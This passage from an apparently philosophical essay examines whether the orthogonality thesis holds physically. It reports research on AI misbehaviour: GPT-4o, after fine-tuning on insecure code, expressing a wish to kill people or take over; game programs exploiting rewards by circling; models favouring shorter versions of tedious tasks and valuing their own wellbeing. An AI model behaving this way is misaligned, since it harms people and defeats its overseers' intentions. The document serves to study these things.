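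This doesn't yet show that the table would violate the laws of nature, because Lloyd's totals depend on the age and density of the universe, and a much larger universe could have the same laws. But the bound he uses for gravity limits the number of bits in any region to roughly the region's surface area divided by the square of the Planck length, which is about 1.6 × 10<sup>−35</sup> metres. A region that held 10<sup>301</sup> bits would have to be roughly 10<sup>100</sup> light years across. Since no signal travels faster than light, the agent would usually have to wait about that many years for an answer. If the bound is a law, an agent that used this table and answered promptly would be nomologically impossible, though still metaphysically possible on the common view that the laws could have been different.

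A table of the actions that make people happiest would be just as big, so the problem isn't specific to paperclips. The example shows that what supports the metaphysical reading may not support the nomological one. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) says that any physically realizable agent must have finite memory, a finite rate of computation and a finite channel to its environment. The paper treats these as physical limits, not engineering problems, and concludes that an agent has to model the world because it cannot mirror it. Your phone can respond sensibly to a 125-character message because it computes a response instead of storing one for every possible message. The nomological reading requires a superintelligent paperclip maximizer that is similarly compact.

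### Goals that do not fit

Finite resources also limit which goals an agent can have. Armstrong excludes goals that would take five planets' worth of material to describe, and goals that would take the agent twenty years to check each time.

These exclusions are broad. Suppose a goal is a ranking of possible outcomes from best to worst. With 100 outcomes, it takes about 525 bits to specify one ranking. If the outcomes are all the situations that 1,000 bits can describe, a typical ranking takes about 10<sup>304</sup> bits, so nearly all of these goals are too big for the observable universe. A commenter on Armstrong's 2012 draft argued more generally that there are uncountably many preference orderings over states of the world, so any countable means of expression misses almost all of them. *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* likewise objects that limits on an agent's memory rule out innumerably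 many goals, which makes the constraint strong rather than weak, as Bostrom's 2012 paper describes it.

If "more or less any final goal" means most of the possible rankings, the nomological reading is false. A defender should concede this and restrict the claim to goals with reasonably short descriptions, which still include every goal anyone has stated. The rankings this leaves out are nearly all patternless lists, and nobody is worried about a machine with one of those as its goal. The restriction doesn't favour benevolent goals, since describing paperclips probably takes far fewer bits than describing human welfare.

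The commenter proposed another solution, an "upscalability" thesis, which holds that if an agent with a certain goal is possible, then a significantly more intelligent agent with the same goal is possible too. This thesis doesn't require specifying which goals are simple enough, but it still implies that if a dim paperclip maximizer is possible, then a clever one is too.

How hard a goal is to pursue matters as well as how long it takes to describe. Yudkowsky gives the example of wanting a certain scrambled summary of the universe's quantum state to equal zero as often as possible. That is quick to say, but we would have no idea how to do it even if aliens paid us. An agent could have this goal and be hopeless at pursuing it. An agent can also have a long goal through a short description that refers to it. Christiano's example, in the comments on Yudkowsky's article, is wanting whatever is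 written in a certain envelope. The agent then only has to remember where the envelope is, but if the contents fill five planets, it will face Armstrong's other problem of spending years checking what it wants.

### The designer argument

A paperclip maximizer's goal is short enough to fit, but that doesn't show that a machine with this goal could be highly intelligent. Armstrong tries to show this for nearly any goal *G* by imagining an agent with unlimited resources that designs one for our world. His argument can be set out like this:

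1. There could be an agent with unlimited resources and goal *G*.
2. If it were given the task, it would design the agent that is most effective at achieving *G* among those that could exist in our world.
3. The agent it designed would be highly intelligent and would have goal *G*.
4. Therefore, a highly intelligent agent with goal *G* can exist in our world.

Armstrong says, correctly, that it doesn't matter that the designer is impossible in practice. The designer is only a way of talking about the best available design, and which designs are available depends on our physics, not the designer's. He also offers a version of the unlimited agent that is easier to picture than AIXI. A supercomputer outside the universe, like Pierre-Simon Laplace's all-knowing demon, works out the future and advises an obedient agent inside it. The computer could simulate every arrangement of a ton of matter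 and keep whichever one led to the most paperclips.

Step 3 is the weak one, because the best possible design can still be bad. An architect with unlimited intelligence could design the tallest possible tower of wet sand, but it would not be very tall. Likewise, if the laws of nature allowed only feeble paperclip maximizers, the designer would come up with the least feeble of them. Armstrong writes that *if* the super-agent can succeed, then the AI can exist in our world. That is true, but the super-agent can succeed only if an efficient agent with goal *G* is physically possible, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

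Step 3 has another gap. A designer who knows the whole future might do best with a stupid machine that follows a script, because the script can already cover everything that will happen. We can exclude this by requiring the machine to succeed from very different starting positions, as Armstrong's working definition of a goal does. Even then, the machine that makes the most paperclips might want something else. If the machine had to live among suspicious rivals, for example, a designer who wanted paperclips might get more of them by building one that cared about the rivals.

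So the argument begs the question if it is meant as a proof, but it is still useful for sorting out objections. Many doubts about paperclip maximizers are about the people who would build them. For example, nobody might know how to specify the goal, or training might go wrong. None of these doubts applies to an unlimited designer. Such a designer could fail only if no physically possible arrangement of matter had both the required intelligence and the goal of maximizing paperclips, and a critic would then need some explanation of why physics rules out that combination.

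Armstrong has a better argument for step 3, although he uses it to support a claim about what humans could build. Armstrong's oracle is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, including hypothetical ones. Suppose that the laws of nature allow both an oracle and a human-level AI whose goal is to make paperclips, and that the two are connected. The human-level AI thinks of possible actions, asks the oracle what each would lead to, and does whatever would produce the most paperclips. The combined system pursues paperclips with superhuman foresight, and we didn't have to assume that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer was possible.

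This argument is not conclusive either. The human-level AI can only ask about actions it thinks of, so it would miss brilliant plans unless the oracle could also suggest them. A critic might also deny that anything could predict so well without having values of its own that interfered. Armstrong answers that every superintelligence has to predict the consequences of its actions, so the critic must think that agents with some goals can have this skill but would lose it if their goals changed. That would be surprising, though it isn't absurd if good prediction depends on judging what is worth attending to.

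### Armstrong's seven denials

Armstrong thinks that the nomological reading looks much more plausible once we see what its opponents are committed to. He says that to deny the thesis is to assert that there is a goal *G* such that, among other things:

1. No efficient real-world algorithm with goal *G* can exist.
2. A being with goal *G* and arbitrarily high intelligence and resources would fail to design one.
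3. A highly motivated human society would fail to design one, even with a million years and huge resources.
4. A human society with plenty of resources and a strong motivation to achieve *G* could not do so.
5. The same is true of any alien society.
6. No pattern of reinforcement learning would train an efficient agent to follow *G*.
7. No evolutionary or environmental pressures would produce one.

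He calls these "extraordinarily strong claims", but adds that the later ones all derive from the first and only illustrate how strong it is. If so, anyone who accepts claim 1 must accept the other six, and the number of claims is no reason to doubt them. A commenter on the draft made much the same complaint. If most goals clash with high intelligence in some way nobody has noticed, as the wish to prove a smarter self's Gödel statement does, then all seven claims follow immediately.

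The list is still useful, because a claim is never more probable than its consequences. Separate evidence against any of the later claims would therefore also be evidence against claim 1. Armstrong thinks we have such evidence against claim 4, which he says runs counter to everything we know about human nature. A human society could make an enormous number of paperclips if it had a good enough reason.

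However, claim 4 follows from claim 1 only if such a society counts as an algorithm with goal *G*. Armstrong counts it as one, and suggests in a footnote that its motivation might be a threat from some powerful being. But people who make paperclips to avoid being destroyed want paperclips only as a means to survival. Because the thesis is about final goals, a critic can agree that these people would succeed and still dispute the thesis by denying that anything could be as effective if it wanted paperclips for their own sake.

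Another commenter noted that "there is a goal *G*" is a very weak claim, because a single goal out of all possible goals would make it true. This makes the denial more plausible than the list suggests, but refuting a thesis about "more or less any" goal would take a large class of such goals, not just one.

The draft added that we can assume the thesis is established until someone produces such a goal with strong arguments. The published paper omits this sentence, which seems wise. The failure to find an obstacle is some evidence that there isn't one, but not enough to establish that nearly every goal is physically possible for a superintelligence.

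One commenter proposed a physical obstacle. A large AI has to consist of separate parts, and because of the speed of light, each part has to act before it hears from the others. Perhaps only a few systems of goals would let the parts cooperate instead of fighting, and perhaps these look a lot like human morality, which solves the same problem for people. An argument of this kind could refute the nomological reading, since it starts from an actual law. But it seems to be a much bigger problem for a machine whose parts each want reward for themselves than for one whose parts all want there to be more paperclips, no matter which part makes them. Parts that share that goal have little to fight about except matters of fact.

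### Christiano's objection about efficiency

The word "efficient" in Armstrong's first denial also needs explaining. In the comments on Yudkowsky's article, Christiano asked whether "arbitrarily powerful" agents include a stupid search that runs on unlimited computing power, or whether they must also use their resources well. He argued that if "can exist" refers to physical possibility, only the second interpretation works, because any physical system probably has limited resources, and a stupid search can't make up for its inefficiency with hardware beyond those limits. On this interpretation, he thought 99% confidence was far too high.

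Yudkowsky replied by proposing that the thesis counts as true if a paperclip maximizer could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with equivalent resources, and about as technologically sophisticated. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, under which the maximizer's efficiency must approach 100% as systems become more sophisticated.

He gave some examples of how the thesis might fail:

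- Systems that simply want to expand their own influence might have a fundamental advantage. A powerful agent may contain many internal processes, and it might take constant effort to stop the ones that are good at spreading themselves from taking over. An agent with simpler values could let them compete.
- Some useful algorithms might work by optimizing what the system senses, so that an agent with goals about anything else would have to spend a constant fraction of its resources on redirecting them.
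- Above a certain scale, the parts of a system might have to be built around its particular goal, because there is no way to point generic behaviour at an arbitrary goal. Agents with more complicated goals would then have to do at least slightly more work.

Christiano thought human values were much more likely to be a casualty than paperclips. He also said the examples mattered less than the fact that "we really don't know what's going on here".

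Most of these failures would make an agent less efficient without making its goal impossible. A paperclip maximizer that needed twice the hardware of its best rival could still be superintelligent, and only levels near the physical maximum would be out of its reach. Bostrom's "more or less any level" might allow for that exception, although Christiano suspected that Bostrom meant to exclude only low levels. The practical effect could also be small. In Christiano's toy model, two projects race to take over the world and their productivity typically varies by a factor of two, so a project with a 5% disadvantage still has about a 48% chance of being the more productive one.

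The nomological reading is threatened only if the loss of effectiveness is enormous. Christiano warned that people easily convince themselves that one approach is 10% as effective as another when it is 0.0001% as effective. That warning applies to the oracle argument, since nobody knows how much effectiveness a superintelligence would lose by having to go through a human-level AI. It is also why he gave so little weight to the argument from unbounded agents on this question.

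### Existing and persisting

A physically possible agent could still be short-lived, like Bostrom's intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid. *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* argues that such cases are far from rare, because logic and physics make innumerable goals directly or indirectly self-undermining.

Simple, outward-looking goals can be unstable too. The commenter who thought the seven denials added nothing suggested a weaker objection to the thesis, that efficient agents with goal *G* can exist, but if their values can drift at all, they soon drift towards the "right" goals. This objection is compatible with the nomological reading, since an agent that wants paperclips for a month is a paperclip maximizer for that month. The commenter thought the objection would be enough for practical purposes, because a dangerous AI could then result only from a deliberate effort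 to make one. That depends on how fast the values drift, since a superintelligence might be able to do a great deal of damage in a month.

An agent may also change its goal on purpose. Bostrom mentions that it might drop part of a goal that takes up a lot of storage and rarely matters, or adopt a goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it. Miller and colleagues develop the point about trust, arguing that an agent will typically rewrite its goal only if it expects to do better by its *old* goal, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly see what its goal is.

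A sequence of such changes can end badly for the original goal. In one of their examples, a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance, and each adopts the goal of making both things, with equal weight, because it expects to get more of what it originally wanted. Then a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips threatens war unless they adopt its goal. By their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The former paperclip maximizer now wants no paperclips to exist, although each change looked like an improvement when it was made. It could have prevented this by adding a rule against any later change that was worse by its original goal, but its ally would then have had less reason to trust it.

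The effect is strongest in what Miller and colleagues call a hyper-competitive environment, where many AIs with the same technology compete for scarce resources, fail to coordinate, and die if they fall slightly behind their neighbours. If an AI gets more resources by giving more weight to being a good ally or a credible enemy, the survivors will be those that give nearly all their weight to being one, and they may all end up with almost the same goal. A former paperclip maximizer would probably keep a little weight on paperclips, because it would likely have ruled out any change that reduced their expected number.

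This is a convergence of goals among intelligent agents, and it requires no moral truths. But it counts only against what Miller and colleagues call strong orthogonality, since the nomological reading requires just one physically possible environment for each pairing. The laws of nature don't require a superintelligence to have rivals near its own strength. Whether a superintelligence that arose from our actual past would have such rivals depends on what else people build and what other intelligent beings exist.

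## Laws that might tie intelligence to goals, and the evidence from actual minds

Even if the universe has room for a superintelligent paperclip maximizer, and the machine has no rivals to appease, a law of nature might prevent anything that intelligent from wanting only paperclips.

No highly intelligent being that we know of has wanted only paperclips, but that may be an accident, like the absence of solid gold moons. A moon of solid uranium-235, by contrast, could not last, because a bare ball of it heavier than about 50 kilograms starts a runaway chain reaction and blows itself apart. Critics of the nomological reading are right only if the laws of nature also rule out superintelligent paperclip maximizers.

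They also need a strict law, one that has no exceptions in any possible world with our laws. Many regularities are only tendencies. Air spreads through a room, and nobody will ever see all of it rush into one corner, but physics permits that. If intelligence merely tended to bring good goals, even as reliably as air spreads out, superintelligent paperclip maximizers would be extremely rare but still nomologically possible.

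As far as anyone knows, the basic laws of physics are not about goals. A strict law tying intelligence to goals would therefore have to be either a further basic law, which hardly anyone proposes, or a consequence of the known ones, which would then imply that no arrangement of matter that plans superbly can have certain goals. A critic who makes the second claim has to explain why planning or learning would rule those goals out.

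### Learning about morality and about everything else

The philosopher Peter Railton hypothesizes in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020) that sensitivity to ethical concerns and the capacity to respond to evidence have a common root, so that a learner cannot fully develop one without the other. He describes this sensitivity as a reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features of a situation and respond appropriately to them. Dung reports that part of the evidence is that psychopaths have cognitive deficits. If Railton is right, a very capable AI might have a responsiveness to ethics that is "not easily removed without serious impairment" of its other abilities.

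The phrase "not easily" allows for exceptions. If it meant "never", any agent without the moral capacity would have to be seriously impaired, which would rule out a superintelligent paperclip maximizer. Dung notes that Railton does not claim that every possible way of building a superintelligence would make it moral. Dung takes the hypothesis to be about what happens by default, and points out that this is compatible with the orthogonality thesis.

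The hypothesis would also be hard to turn into a strict law linking intelligence to goals, because it is about how minds develop. A mind might need moral responses while it learns but be able to lose them afterwards. The nomological reading also does not require the agent to have learned anything.

Dung's main reply is that being excellent at moral reasoning need not change a machine's goals. This works well against the claim that intelligence brings the ability to *detect* what matters morally, but less well against Railton's full definition, which also includes responding appropriately. A machine that turns people into paperclips is not responding appropriately to them. If general learning required appropriate responses, and not just knowledge of which responses are appropriate, Dung's reply would not answer Railton's argument.

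However, the evidence from psychopaths is too weak to establish that, because it comes from human brains. Sekatskaya notes that every animal that can plan rationally can also start acting on its own, whereas a language model can analyse a problem in depth and remain passive. She concludes that the link between these capacities in animals is an evolutionary contingency. The link between moral and other learning in humans could be one too.

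### Values as a filter on what matters

Francis Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that intelligent agents, machines as well as animals, use values to decide what to ignore. They can't examine everything that might be relevant to a decision, a difficulty AI researchers call the frame problem. With about 30 possible moves per turn and 60 turns, a chess player would have about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> sequences to consider. A 500-word answer using a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10<sup>2000</sup> forms. No physical computer could check them all, so an intelligent agent has to ignore nearly everything. An animal's eyes, for example, pick out dangers and opportunities and mostly skip the background.

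He thinks language models avoid the problem by absorbing human values along with human knowledge. When a model plans a paperclip factory, it goes directly to plausible steps, which don't include using people as raw material. An AI that judged every step only by its effect on the number of paperclips would face the combinatorial explosion again.

The limit on exhaustive search is strict, but it applies to every goal, including the goal of helping people. The critic has to show that an agent with a silly goal could not find shortcuts, and chess programs are some evidence that it could. AlphaZero examines a minute fraction of the possible sequences of moves because it has learned, by playing against itself, which positions tend to lead to a win. A paperclip maximizer could likewise learn to track steel prices and ignore sunsets.

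Heylighen would answer that chess is a closed world, while in the real world the obstacles to making paperclips include hurricanes, rust, nesting birds and software bugs, and nobody could ever list them all. That is true, but human factory managers make paperclips without a complete list. A superintelligence needs to handle obstacles much better than we do, but not perfectly. Heylighen himself concludes that an AI obsessed with one measure is "astronomically unlikely" to gain the power to exterminate humanity, which describes a very strong tendency rather than a law.

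Part of his argument could support a narrower law, that nothing with only one final goal can be generally intelligent. Organisms have many conflicting values that keep each other in check, and he thinks this makes them flexible. A strict law of this kind would rule out the pure paperclip maximizer and every other single-minded agent, including one that cared only about relieving suffering. This would be a large exception to the thesis, but it would not connect intelligence with good values, since a mind might still have several final goals that were all trivial, such as making paperclips and collecting postage stamps.

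### Selection for self-preservation

Animals evolved a drive to survive because those without one left few descendants. Some critics of the thesis expect similar selection among machines. If AIs compete and rewrite themselves, the ones that value their own survival, or value intelligence for its own sake, should displace the ones that value paperclips.

Selection against paperclip maximizers could be an important fact about the future, but it is a poor candidate for a law that forbids them, because selection can only remove variants that already exist. Suppose that paperclip maximizers and self-preservers start out equally common, and that the maximizers leave 5% fewer copies in each generation. After 100 generations, the maximizers would make up about 0.6% of the population, which is rare but not impossible. Without competitors, they would not decline at all.

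The disadvantage might also be small. A paperclip maximizer has a good reason to survive, since it can't make paperclips if it is destroyed. It is unclear, too, which goals selection would favour. Heylighen points out that people keep the AI systems they find useful, and he expects this to make AIs submissive rather than selfish.

### How much a strict law would exclude

If a strict law tied intelligence to goals, its effect on the metaphysical reading would depend partly on what laws of nature are. Humeans think that laws only summarize what happens. In David Lewis's version, laws are the regularities in the summary of the world's history that best balances simplicity against detail. On this view, worlds with different histories can have different laws, so a pairing that our laws forbid could still be metaphysically possible.

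Shoemaker and the philosopher Alexander Bird think that laws follow from the essences of things. On this view, nothing could have negative charge without repelling other negative charges, because repelling them is part of what negative charge is. Bird argued that salt necessarily dissolves in water, because any world that contains salt must have the electrical forces that hold salt together, and the same forces make water pull it apart. So anything that is nomologically impossible for salt is also metaphysically impossible for it.

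If Bird is right and a strict law prevents our kind of matter from forming a superintelligent paperclip maximizer, no possible world contains such a machine made of that matter. But skill at planning does not depend on any particular kind of matter, so a world with different particles might contain one. Ruling that out would also require assuming that the same basic properties exist in every world, or that the law comes from the nature of planning.

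Even a Humean would have to give up the metaphysical reading of the thesis if the connection between intelligence and goals turned out to be mathematical. Mathematical truths, such as the number of possible chess games, don't depend on the laws of physics. If someone proved that no algorithm could plan superbly without having certain goals, the theorem would hold in every possible world, whichever theory of laws is correct.

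### Human beings as witnesses

Whatever is actual is possible, so a single mind that has a certain level of intelligence and a certain goal shows that no law excludes that combination. Humans provide many such combinations, since people of similar intelligence have devoted themselves to number theory, God, their children, stamp collecting and genocide. The same goal also occurs at very different levels of intelligence, since a mouse and a physicist both want food.

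Surveys show some of the ordinary variety in people's values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorted about 95,000 people's answers from the World Values Survey into five types. People in the largest group, at 37.1%, scored high on stimulation and independence. Another 24.4% had subdued scores on all ten values measured. People in the rarest group, at 10.5%, strongly desired stimulation, independence and power.

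These differences may not be in final goals. Dung suggests one could identify people's final goals with basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people do not reason their way out of. Much of the variety would then be in how people satisfy the same few drives. He also allows that intelligence and final goals might be independent in AI systems but not in humans.

Even if we count religion and stamp collecting as final goals, nobody has only one final goal. The most devoted stamp collector also wants to eat. Humans therefore show that intelligence is compatible with some very strange interests, but not that an intelligent mind could have one such interest and no others.

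### One training method, many rewards

Machines are not limited to human drives. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to get more of it. Dung observes that this method can make a system excellent at maximizing more or less any reward function. In practice, he adds, rewards must not come too rarely, or the program will have too little to learn from.

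Designers' mistakes show that a program can become very good at something worthless without that skill changing what it pursues. Dung describes game-playing programs that learned to collect points by moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing as the designers intended. A person might get bored and wonder what the points were for, but the programs did not.

If such a program has a final goal, it is an example of skill combined with a silly goal, but the skill is narrow. Dung leaves open whether a wide range of rewards could also produce the ability to solve a wide range of real problems. A machine rewarded for stacking blocks might never learn chemistry, whereas one rewarded for making paperclips might learn a great deal, because it would have to overcome physical obstacles and opposition from people. If broad ability required a particular kind of reward during training, this would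 restrict one way of producing minds without showing that no physically possible mind could combine the ability with another goal.

The problem with AIXI also arises here, because a program rewarded for making paperclips might want the rewards rather than the paperclips. Dung adds that it is harder to say what final goals a system would have if it learned in some other way. Today's language models learn mainly by predicting text, and developers then use reinforcement learning to shape their answers.

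### Misbehaviour that spreads

Language models have much broader abilities than game-playing programs, and researchers can change how they behave with a little extra training, called fine-tuning. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with security holes. When they then asked it questions unrelated to code, it sometimes expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment.

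The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards for showing interesting behaviour, and 6% on 48 questions that they had registered in advance. Models that learned from secure code did not show the effect. In a control described in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the effect also largely disappeared when the same insecure code came with the explanation that it was for a security course. So the effect seems to depend less on the code itself than on what the code implies about whoever wrote it.

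Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models. They trained separate copies of each model on secure and insecure code, then had each copy complete 240 neutral sentences three times. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A copy trained on secure code continued "end the friendship", while a copy of the same model trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun. Another AI scored the answers from 0 to 10. Only two of the 12 models were significantly worse after insecure code in both of two training runs, and these were among the largest, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters. Across all the models, including GPT-4o, the correlation between model size and the strength of the effect was 0.67.

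Copies of the models saved during training show that, on average, those that became misaligned had acquired 93% of their skill at writing insecure code before any significant misalignment appeared. A model can have nearly the same coding skill with or without the change in outlook, which is hard to reconcile with a strict law linking skill and outlook at this level.

The experiments in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* suggest the same conclusion. The researchers found a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that existed before fine-tuning. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding activity along them to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4%.

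These results also suggest that values do not vary independently of *each other*. Training a model to do one bad thing can make it do many. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that training on insecure code tends to produce attempts at control and violations of privacy, while training on incorrect advice tends to produce directly harmful recommendations. Researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects. But a law that linked bad goals to each other would not link any of them to intelligence, and the correlation with model size is the opposite of what we would expect if greater ability protected a model's good values.

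### Preferences that grow more alike

The best evidence on the other side comes from studies of what language models prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, then looked for a utility score for each outcome that would predict the choices.

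More capable models had more consistent preferences. One test measured how often a model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce such a cycle a quarter of the time, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%. The models' preferences also became more similar to each other as their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went up. If intelligence and goals were unrelated, one might have expected preferences to vary as much among the more capable models as among the others.

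Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the convergence comes from training on overlapping data. If so, it is a tendency of models trained this way, not a law about intelligence. Similarly, as two students study the same textbook more thoroughly, they will agree more, including about its mistakes. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train equally capable models on very different material and see whether they still converged.

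The models' shared preferences are not especially moral either. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Although the preferences are similar across models, training can still change them. The researchers retrained a model to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias even in new scenarios.

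Later studies with newer models confirm some of these findings and complicate others. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026) tested 20 models, up to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and had them carry out the tasks they chose. Again, the more capable models were more consistent. The models largely agreed on which types of question they preferred to answer, with a median rank correlation of about 0.79 between pairs. For professional tasks, the figure was only 0.5 to 0.6, and a few pairs hardly agreed at all. Given free time and some software tools, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

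Zhang and colleagues compared 106 models with the people in the World Values Survey and found that the models formed a tight cluster at the edge of the human range. Most models were further from the nearest country than any two countries were from each other. They attribute this to alignment training, in which companies deliberately make their models stable and controllable. Like the explanation based on shared data, this one is about how people currently make models, and people could make them differently.

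### Whether the models have final goals

All of this bears on the orthogonality thesis only if a model's preferences are evidence of its final goals. A preference that shows up in a questionnaire may not affect anything else the model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, measured the preferences of seven models well enough to predict about 94% of their further choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and other texts for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their entry won. If the preferences motivated the models, the models should have written better when they favoured the outcome.

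The models did not write better entries when the prize was an outcome they favoured. Judges who did not know about the prizes preferred those entries 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to try hard raised the figure to 76.8%, so they were capable of doing better. The entries got worse when the prize would fund something harmful. So models respond to some consequences, perhaps because developers have trained them to avoid harm, but not to the ranking of outcomes that their choices revealed.

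Preferences also depend on the setting. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) put the same kinds of choices to five models during different tasks, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The models ranked the outcomes in broadly the same order across tasks, but the rates at which a model would trade one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. This matters because an agent's final goal is supposed to stay the same across tasks.

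Heylighen goes further and says that language models have no goals of their own, only those that users give them in prompts. Some of Wang and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this. For example, the models often chose the shorter version of a tedious task, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models, although no user asked for it and companies have good reason to train against it. Still, this might be a habit of choosing rather than an outcome that the models plan to bring about. The experiments mostly do not test whether a model reaches similar outcomes from different starting positions, as Armstrong's definition of a goal requires.

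The models in these studies seem to have stable dispositions, but the case that they have final goals seems weak. The fine-tuned GPT-4o shows that broad competence can coexist with hostile answers, but not that it can coexist with a hostile final goal. The program that circles for points more plausibly has a goal, but it isn't generally intelligent.

### From one level of intelligence to the next

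A machine about as clever as a person that clearly wanted only paperclips would not prove that a superintelligence could have the same goal. The thesis makes a separate claim about each level of intelligence, and a law might take effect only above a certain level. Similarly, a one-kilogram ball of uranium-235 can sit on a shelf for centuries, but a one-tonne ball cannot because it exceeds the critical mass.

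Emergent misalignment is a small example of how results can change with scale. Schreiber and Goldstein found it consistently only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Someone who studied only smaller models could have concluded that training on insecure code does not reliably make a model broadly misaligned.

It is easier to show that a less intelligent agent could have the same goal, if one can always make an agent less intelligent. Showing that a more intelligent agent could have it requires something like the "upscalability" thesis that a commenter proposed to Armstrong. Trends across existing models give some inductive support for claims about larger ones, but they do not all point in the same direction. Larger models are more susceptible to emergent misalignment, and they also agree more about what to prefer.

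## How critics and defenders argue from the gaps between the readings

Evidence about current models bears mostly on what future machines will probably be like, and none of the three readings of the orthogonality thesis includes a claim about probability. Yet people often cite the thesis when arguing about what AI will do, and critics commonly complain that its defenders switch between what is possible and what is likely.

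### The charge of a switch

*A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, calls this a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone makes a bold claim (the bailey), retreats to a modest one (the motte) when challenged, and returns to the bold one afterwards.

The post separates a modest claim from two bolder ones. The modest claim is that nearly any goal could in theory go with high intelligence, so AI will not necessarily be friendly. The first bolder claim is that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI, which the post's author finds plausible but thinks needs its own evidence. The second is that intelligence and goals are almost unrelated, so a superintelligence will almost certainly have goals that are bad for us. The author blames Bostrom's and Armstrong's wording for misleading readers, but doesn't think they meant to mislead anyone.

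The word "orthogonal" is part of the problem, because in statistics it often means "uncorrelated". Bostrom uses it to describe the axes of a graph, which can be perpendicular even when the variables are correlated. For example, a graph of income against age has perpendicular axes even if older people earn more.

The author also objects to Armstrong's claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on final goals, which could suggest that every goal is about equally likely. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that anyone who reads it that way doesn't know what "constraint" means. He seems to be right. A law that lets shops open at any hour puts little constraint on them, but most will still open during the day. Armstrong's conclusion that we cannot "rely on" a superintelligence being moral is more ambiguous. If relying on something requires certainty,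 one possible immoral superintelligence is enough to support the warning. But we rely on many things that are only very probable, and the bare possibility that they will fail is no reason to stop relying on them.

The author ran two small polls on how people understood the thesis. In the first, 14 of 16 respondents said it implies "no relationship or only an extremely weak relationship" between intelligence and goals. Someone then pointed out that "no relationship" might only mean that neither logically implies the other. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility, but an early comment had called the statistical answer clearly false, which may have discouraged people from choosing it. The share who took the thesis to deny a relationship was therefore 88% in the first poll and at most 23% in the second. The author guesses that the share among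 forum members who know the thesis is between 20% and 80%, which covers most of that range. Both polls had too few respondents to establish how common the confusion is.

Published examples are better evidence that it happens. The post quotes a paper on preparing for global catastrophes, by David Denkenberger and colleagues, that cites Bostrom for the claim that an AI's goals would be "essentially arbitrary".

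Other critics think the switch is about how long a goal lasts. A commenter on the forum post *Orthogonality is expensive* says that people use the thesis to argue that a dumb AI with a silly goal will keep that goal as it becomes hyper-intelligent. In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, the blogger lumpenspace (2026) accepts that a "genius paperclip maximizer mathematically exists" somewhere among possible minds, but objects that the example also leads people to assume that a silly goal would survive self-modification and competition. That assumption is much stronger than the nomological reading, which a paperclip maximizer that lasted a month would satisfy.

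Defenders replied that the thesis had never been about which minds would emerge from competition, and asked who held the view the blogger was attacking. The blogger answers that predictions of doom usually depend on that view. Those predictions require powerful machines to keep goals that are bad for people, but the goals don't have to be silly. The blogger expects competition to favour agents that value intelligence itself, but does not claim they would be safe.

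### True but useless

Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, calls the thesis "true-but-useless" when people defend it and "useful-but-implausible" when they use it to support further conclusions. He tests it by asking whether there could be arbitrarily powerful agents that have circular preferences (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A), that want as much phlogiston as possible (the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off), or that cannot reflect on themselves.

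Defenders told Geraschenko that circular preferences are not counterexamples to the orthogonality thesis, because "goal space" excludes them. He replies that if goal space contains every goal that our current understanding of intelligence allows, the thesis is probably false, since we are likely to discover more restrictions. If it contains only the goals that powerful agents can have, he argues, the thesis is a tautology.

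A defender can avoid both options by listing the exceptions in advance, as Armstrong does. The thesis could then turn out to be false, so it is not a tautology, and a newly discovered exception would refute it only if it covered a large class of goals. Yudkowsky gave Geraschenko a similar reply, saying that the arguments he knows of that depend on the thesis still work if circular preferences are excluded, because a friendly AI and a paperclip maximizer should both still be possible.

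Geraschenko argues more convincingly that the arguments for the thesis may not apply to "agents we ought to care about". Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction when he says that powerful agents that cannot reflect may exist "in math-space", but that it isn't clear most AIs would be like that in the long run. A critic can say the same about paperclip maximizers. Yudkowsky would point to the tiling agents, but their designs need so much computation that they are better evidence of what is possible than of what to expect.

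### Whether Bostrom inferred probability from possibility

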